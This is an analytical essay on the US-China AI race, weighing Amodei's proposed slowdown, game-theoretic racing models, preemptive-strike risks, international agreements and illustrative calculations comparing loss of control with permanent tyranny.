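His argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage in compute. He considers the objections that export controls might fail, and that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If the advantage lasts, though, the United States can be careful without first getting further ahead in models.

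### Reactions and commercial interests

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto. President Trump opposed it, saying calls for a slowdown were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego. His opposition matters because Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants would be legally difficult without the government's support.

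Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected that the plan would make it harder to win the AI race, whether by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Amodei wants tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Leavy thinks China already leads in open models, and notes that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Falling behind in open models is a real drawback for anyone who worries about Chinese influence over rules and norms, but it matters less to someone worried about conquest, since free models also give other countries the means to defend themselves.

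Karpf asked why the head of the leading company should set the pace. A company in front benefits if everyone agrees to slow down, and Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. It had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares, telling investors its potential market was worth about $30 trillion.

Tegmark had made nearly the opposite charge in 2024, when Amodei's entente strategy called for "scaling quickly". In *The Hopium Wars*, he left open whether the strategy was meant to avoid regulation, but remarked that the tobacco and oil industries had also produced creative arguments against regulation.

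Both suspicions could be right, since Anthropic was a challenger in 2024 and the leader in 2026. Neither shows that Amodei's reasoning is wrong. Slowing down also has drawbacks for Anthropic, and a company interested only in its share price might not have publicized the dangers of its product two months before a stock-market listing, although talk of enormous power can also impress investors. Amodei has asked for restrictions on Chinese access to chips both when calling for speed and when calling for caution. These restrictions directly help his company, so independent support for them deserves more weight than his own.

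### Racing and loss of control

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks the race to build AI as capable as humans at nearly every mental task is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building such AI than to controlling it. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that people could lose control of such AI. They differ from him mainly in expecting people to keep control.

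A race can also make the loss of control more likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. It has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ means that skill counts for more and risk-taking for less.
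- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. In the model's equilibrium, no team would want to change its choice, given what the others are doing.

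The results depend on what the teams know about one another. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams with μ equal to 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. The danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak will gamble to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close will neglect safety to stay in front. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. If all the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

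The row in which everyone knows everything is the closest to reality, since companies and outside testers publish scores constantly. There, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, because a bigger lead makes the leader safer. But halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A developer who believes that a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction has an enmity of 1 and needs the largest lead to reach a given safety level.

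A proponent of a democratic lead can answer that a rival might really impose a permanent tyranny, in which case pretending otherwise would be a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by other means, such as sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. These measures would reduce the danger itself.

The model treats the race as a single event in which no team can attack another, sign a treaty or refuse to take part. It also assumes that neglecting safety always makes a team faster, which OpenAI's lost months call into question. Its percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts.

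### Attack before the finish

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand what it would mean and act rationally to survive. These are the main assumptions behind the race. They conclude that to win, a country would have to get past the dangers of war with its rivals, loss of control of the AI, and a seizure of power by whoever ran the project at home.

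An American project that threatened China's and Russia's nuclear deterrents could lead to war, because both countries would have reason to attack it before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders thought the project had a 40 percent chance of ending their country's independence, a strike that was certain to stop it and carried a 20 percent chance of a ruinous nuclear war would look safer than waiting.

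Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without this risk of attack. Rivals could fail to understand the stakes, the project could stay secret, or rivals could still believe they might win. A large public lead would give more time for safety, but it would also make an attack more tempting because rivals would no longer believe they might win.

Bauschard similarly writes that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

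Aschenbrenner also saw this danger, and thought there was a real chance that the last stage of the race would happen during a world war. He wanted to offer China a deal only once American victory was certain, but China would then have to trust a country that would soon be strong enough to break any promise. The offer would be more believable if it came earlier, while China could still refuse it.

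China's leaders do not seem to expect superintelligence soon, so they have little reason to attack now. The risk would grow if they came to share Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence could do.

### How belief can create a race

Katzke and Futerman call the contest a "trust dilemma", in which each side most prefers that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

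Invented scores illustrate the difference. Suppose a country gets 4 points if it and its rival both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only the rival races. Holding back is then the better choice if the country thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 4 points and mutual restraint 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

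Governments will disagree about which set of scores is right, because those that think superintelligence is easy to control will rate racing alone much higher than those that fear losing control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief can cause a race that neither country wanted. The United States started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was far from having one, but the project went on. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

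Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States should assume it would face a full Chinese effort to build human-level AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build it first. Chinese officials can read both documents, and Tegmark thinks an American race would practically guarantee a Chinese one.

Describing China as a danger may also make cooperation harder. In a letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". He cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He recommended emphasising what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they limited nuclear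 arms.

### When the autocracy comes second

Winning the race would not by itself prevent a permanent dictatorship in the country that lost. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, China gets AI as capable as that year's best American models in 2029 or 2030. The Chinese Communist Party would then have whatever tools of repression such AI makes possible.

Such a delay gives the regime a little more time to fall by ordinary means. An autocracy with the typical 5 percent yearly risk of collapse has about a 10 percent chance of falling in two years and a 40 percent chance in ten. Dominant-party regimes like China's usually last longer. At a 2 percent yearly risk, the chances are about 4 percent in two years and 18 percent in ten.

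A lead of 12 to 24 months would do little for people in China unless democracies used it to change what Beijing does. Chip controls could do more, but only if they lasted much longer than two years.

A democratic lead could still keep other countries free, so people who fear global lock-in have a much better reason to want one than people mainly concerned about those already living under autocracy.

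### Alternatives to a lead

A balance of power would leave several countries with comparable AI and none able to dominate. Aschenbrenner wrote in a footnote that this worked for nuclear weapons in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. With AI, he argued, a few months' advantage might be decisive, so the balance would collapse as soon as one country cheated. His objection depends on the Dominance premise. If a small lead is not decisive, a balance could hold and democracies would have less need to race. In either case, each government could still use AI against its own people.

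Countries could also agree on limits. Kumari summarises the agreements that Amodei considers. The narrowest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Others would involve testing models for acute risks, setting up a global standards body or limiting how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei thinks a limit on the overall rate of progress would be much harder to achieve, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. He would accept an agreement only if the parties could check compliance thoroughly, or if it was so limited that cheating could not give one side an overwhelming military advantage.

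Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They say these are the conditions under which inspection has worked before. I doubt such a project would be easy to distinguish today, because companies train their most advanced models in the same kind of data centres that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but they would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing.

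Several proposals try to make an agreement easier to reach:

- Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, while developing technology that would let distrustful countries check on each other. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs.
- Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down.
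- The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process on checking advanced AI, with a prominent role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks.

Salib's point is a problem for Amodei, who wants both an agreement with China and a widening lead over it. Chinese leaders would have little reason to sign an agreement that preserved that lead.

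Tegmark's alternative begins with national safety standards rather than a treaty. Each country would allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, if it met those standards. Companies could not deploy human-level AI until they showed, with numbers, that it was safe enough, much as makers of jet engines must prove a very low failure rate. China would adopt such rules for its own protection, and it and the United States could then press other countries to follow.

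Tegmark's rules would address loss of control, but they offer little protection against dictatorship. Facial recognition and police databases are tool AI, which the rules allow, and a dictator wants AI he can control. The rules would help prevent permanent tyranny only if it required the more powerful systems they forbid.

A taboo on using AI for repression would address that danger directly. Amodei suggested in January 2026 that the world should treat the worst abuses, such as mass surveillance with powerful AI, as crimes against humanity. The taboo would also bind democracies, and it might discourage companies from selling the tools. But governments could hide violations inside their police networks. Bashar al-Asad's government used sarin in 2013 despite a taboo on chemical weapons that was nearly ninety years old.

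After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Axios reported that they had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. They also planned a channel for discussing AI incidents, similar to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That hotline made misunderstandings less likely but did not limit any weapons. The two countries are still competing over computing power, and in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's remote access to American chips. The planned talks do not obviously cover repression inside China.

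### The choice in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows what the case for racing requires. Suppose a race raises the chance that people lose control of AI from 10 to 15 percent. If they keep control, the race cuts the chance that an autocracy wins from 30 to 10 percent.

Suppose also that an autocratic winner creates a permanent tyranny half the time and that a democratic winner does so with probability *t*. Treat loss of control and permanent tyranny as equally bad. The total chance of disaster is then:

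- without a race, 0.10 + 0.90 × (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × *t*) = 0.235 + 0.63*t*
- with a race, 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × *t*) = 0.1925 + 0.765*t*

Racing is better only if *t*, the chance that a democratic winner turns into a tyranny, is less than about 31 percent. Racing makes a democratic winner more likely, so it becomes less attractive as *t* rises.

Many people would put *t* well below 31 percent. But if a democracy had a 1 percent chance each year of falling to an irremovable leader, its cumulative chance of doing so would pass 31 percent within 38 years.

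The result also depends on the other numbers. If racing raised the chance of losing control to 20 percent instead of 15, racing would be worse even if democracies never became tyrannies. If racing cut the autocracy's chance of winning only to 20 percent, it would at best be as good as not racing. But if three-quarters of autocratic winners created a permanent tyranny, racing would be better for any *t* below about 66 percent.

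A reader who replied to Tegmark's essay said the main disagreement was whether loss of control is more likely or more dangerous than lasting authoritarian rule. With the original numbers, even if *t* is zero, racing is the worse choice for anyone who considers permanent tyranny less than about 54 percent as bad as losing control. People who expect uncontrolled AI to kill everyone may well rate tyranny that low, since people under a tyranny at least survive.

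The table adds two alternatives to racing and doing nothing, again with invented numbers. In one, chip controls slow the autocracy while democracies develop AI no faster than before. In the other, both sides keep to an agreement that halves the chance of losing control and leaves the autocracy's chance of winning unchanged.

| Policy | Loss of control | Autocracy wins, if people keep control | Total disaster, *t* = 0 | Total disaster, *t* = 10% | Total disaster, *t* = 40% |
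|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 10% | 30% | 23.5% | 29.8% | 48.7% |
| Race | 15% | 10% | 19.3% | 26.9% | 49.9% |
| Chip controls only | 10% | 20% | 19.0% | 26.2% | 47.8% |
| Agreement that holds | 5% | 30% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 45.9% |

Chip controls do slightly better than racing in this example. They reduce the autocracy's chance of winning only half as much as racing does, but they do not make loss of control more likely. The example leaves out war, which would count against racing and perhaps against chip controls too.

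The agreement looks best at the higher values of *t*, but only while both sides keep it. If the autocracy secretly cheated and raised its chance of winning to 50 percent, the total chance of disaster with *t* at 10 percent would be 33.5 percent, higher than with either racing or doing nothing. On these numbers, an agreement is better than a race only if the chance of such cheating is below about 13 percent.
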